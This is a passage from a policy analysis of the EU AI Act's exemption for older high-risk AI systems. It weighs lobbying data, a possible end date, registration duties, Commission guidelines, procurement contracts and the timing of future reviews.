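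Soares reports that 69% of the Commission's lobbying meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with NGOs. These figures show unequal access, which isn't the same as influence. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which compiled them, campaign against corporate lobbying, but that isn't a reason to doubt the count. A regulator would expect to meet the companies it regulates more often than anyone else, and the figures don't show what anyone asked for or whether they got it. The 2025 meetings also can't explain where the exemption came from, because the Commission had proposed it four years earlier. At most, they may help explain why the Commission extended it. Industry also lost some arguments, including the one about registration.

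How the Commission consulted people may matter more. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory told Soares about a session with 11 or 12 participants, all but one from industry. His organisation and LobbyControl also criticise a poll in which organisers asked participants which provisions were "unnecessarily burdensome and costly for industry". People answering that question have little reason to mention an exemption that is too wide.

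Critics could also respond through the Commission's consultations in spring 2025, which drew 718 responses, and a later call for evidence, which drew 513. In the call for evidence, business groups asked for new dates for the high-risk rules, while NGOs and citizens disputed the need for new dates, according to Niestadt.

### What would an end date achieve?

The only official work under way in early December 2026 that could narrow the exemption is the Commission's guidelines on substantial modification. There is no public proposal to add an end date, although this would be the most direct remedy.

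Under Spain's version, private Annex III systems would have to comply within two years and eight months of the rules taking effect, and Annex I systems within two years. Many products would still be exempt when those deadlines arrived. If providers redesign or withdraw 30% of exempt Annex III products a year, about 39% would still be exempt in August 2030, compared with about 75% at a rate of 10% a year.

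An end date would also reduce the incentive to rush. If the running costs of compliance are €30,000 a year, an exemption that lasted until August 2030 would save a hiring tool's provider about €80,000, compared with €300,000 for one that lasted ten years.

The cost of complying would fall most heavily on small providers without a quality management system, and some would withdraw their products instead. Lawmakers could reduce this burden by accepting lighter documentation or by applying the end date only to new sales, as they did for medical devices. A small lender could then keep its formula, but a supermarket could also keep an untested hiring tool indefinitely.

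Only the Parliament and the Council can add an end date to the exemption, normally after the Commission proposes one. EU law on retroactivity wouldn't stop them, but the longer they wait, the more notice firms can reasonably expect.

### Could lawmakers restore the old cut-off?

Lawmakers could have postponed the rules and left the cut-off at 2 August 2026. Providers would have been no worse off than under the 2024 Act, and the cut-off date would have needed no redrafting.

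Restoring that cut-off now would be harder. Firms that have launched products since August 2026 could say they relied on the new cut-off, and they would have at most a year to prepare for the Annex III rules. A court might still accept the change, because the duties would apply only to the future, but lawmakers would have to act quickly to give fair notice.

It would also leave unchanged systems from before August 2026 exempt, whereas Spain's end date would cover them too.

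The rules could also be delayed again. Because the cut-off now follows the date the rules start, any further delay would exempt more systems unless lawmakers set the cut-off separately. The German AI Association wanted the start dates to move automatically if technical standards were late. Lawmakers rejected automatic changes, but a future law could still postpone the rules.

### Should exempt systems at least be registered?

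A register would make exempt systems visible without requiring providers to rebuild them. Each provider could enter the product's purpose, the date of its first sale in the EU and a short description of its design at the cut-off. This would take little work in 2027, while the information is still easy to find.

The data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS, made most of the arguments for registration when the Commission proposed to drop it for another group, systems that have a listed use but that their providers judge not to be high-risk. They objected that registration informs the public and the authorities, and lets customers check a product before they use it. They also warned that without registration, providers would be more tempted to claim that their systems weren't high-risk.

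Governments largely agreed. By 12 February, they were discussing the Council of the EU's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a draft that restored a simpler registration duty. In recital 22 of the European Union's final law, lawmakers call registering systems that supposedly pose no significant risk "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". The case for registering exempt systems is stronger, because they are high-risk by definition.

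The German AI Association thought this registration served no purpose, because providers must already document their conclusion and show it to authorities on request. That argument doesn't work for exempt systems, whose providers don't have to document anything.

Lawmakers could also require providers of exempt systems to report serious incidents, as the Cyber Resilience Act does for older products. Neither duty would force anyone to fix a biased tool, but regulators would know which systems to examine. Both would need an amendment to the Act, because the Commission can't create new duties through guidelines.

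### What could narrow the exemption without a new EU law?

The Commission's guidelines could matter almost as much as an end date. If a strict reading of "significant change" meant that 30% of exempt products lost the exemption each year instead of 10%, the share still exempt after ten years would fall from 35% to 3%. But the guidelines won't bind the courts, and the Commission can't use them to rewrite the article. Very strict guidelines would also discourage companies from improving their products.

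A court could narrow the exemption by rejecting recital 39 and giving every copy of a system its own date, although this would help less with cloud services. A ruling would also take time, because no dispute about an exempt system can arise before December 2027 and a reference to the Court of Justice usually takes more than a year.

The German AI Association seems to have seen this kind of risk. It asked lawmakers to put the protection for older systems in the article itself so that providers wouldn't have to rely on recitals. Lawmakers left the "type and model" rule in a recital, so the rule is still open to dispute.

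Buyers could act soonest. An employer can refuse to buy an exempt tool unless the provider tests it for bias, keeps logs and supplies documentation. Public buyers already have EU model clauses for high-risk AI, updated in 2025, which private companies could adapt. Contract terms work best for large customers, since a small shop can't dictate terms to a software firm. A rejected job applicant might never learn that the contract exists, and usually can't enforce it.

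The German AI Association complains that large customers use contracts to pass their own duties to small providers that have no control over how customers use the product, and it wants legal limits on this. A limit that only stopped customers from passing on their own duties would still let an employer ask for the tests that the exemption leaves out, but a broader one could prevent this.

Article 2(11) of the Act also lets national governments adopt rules on employers' use of AI that protect workers better than the Act does. A country could require every employer to tell staff about AI tools used at work and have them tested, however old the software is. It's less certain that such rules could cover job applicants, who aren't yet the employer's workers.

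### When will the EU look at the exemption again?

Article 112 of the 2024 Act requires the Commission to evaluate the whole law by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that, and to propose amendments if appropriate. A narrower review, due by 2 August 2028, covers subjects such as the list of high-risk uses and the supervision system.

The amending regulation took eight months from proposal to publication, and the original Act took more than three years. If in August 2029 the Commission proposed an end date for the exemption, the end date would become law between spring 2030 and autumn 2032 at those speeds. Companies would then need a transition period.

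The evaluation may not cover the exemption, since Article 112 doesn't list it as a subject. The Commission would also have trouble judging the exemption's effects, because nobody has to report how many exempt systems there are or what they do. It would need to start surveying providers and employers well before 2029.

The Commission is already carrying out another review, a "fitness check" of all the EU's digital rules, and the public consultation for it closed in March 2026. It is meant to examine the combined burden of those rules on companies, so it's more likely to lead to further cuts than to new duties for older systems.
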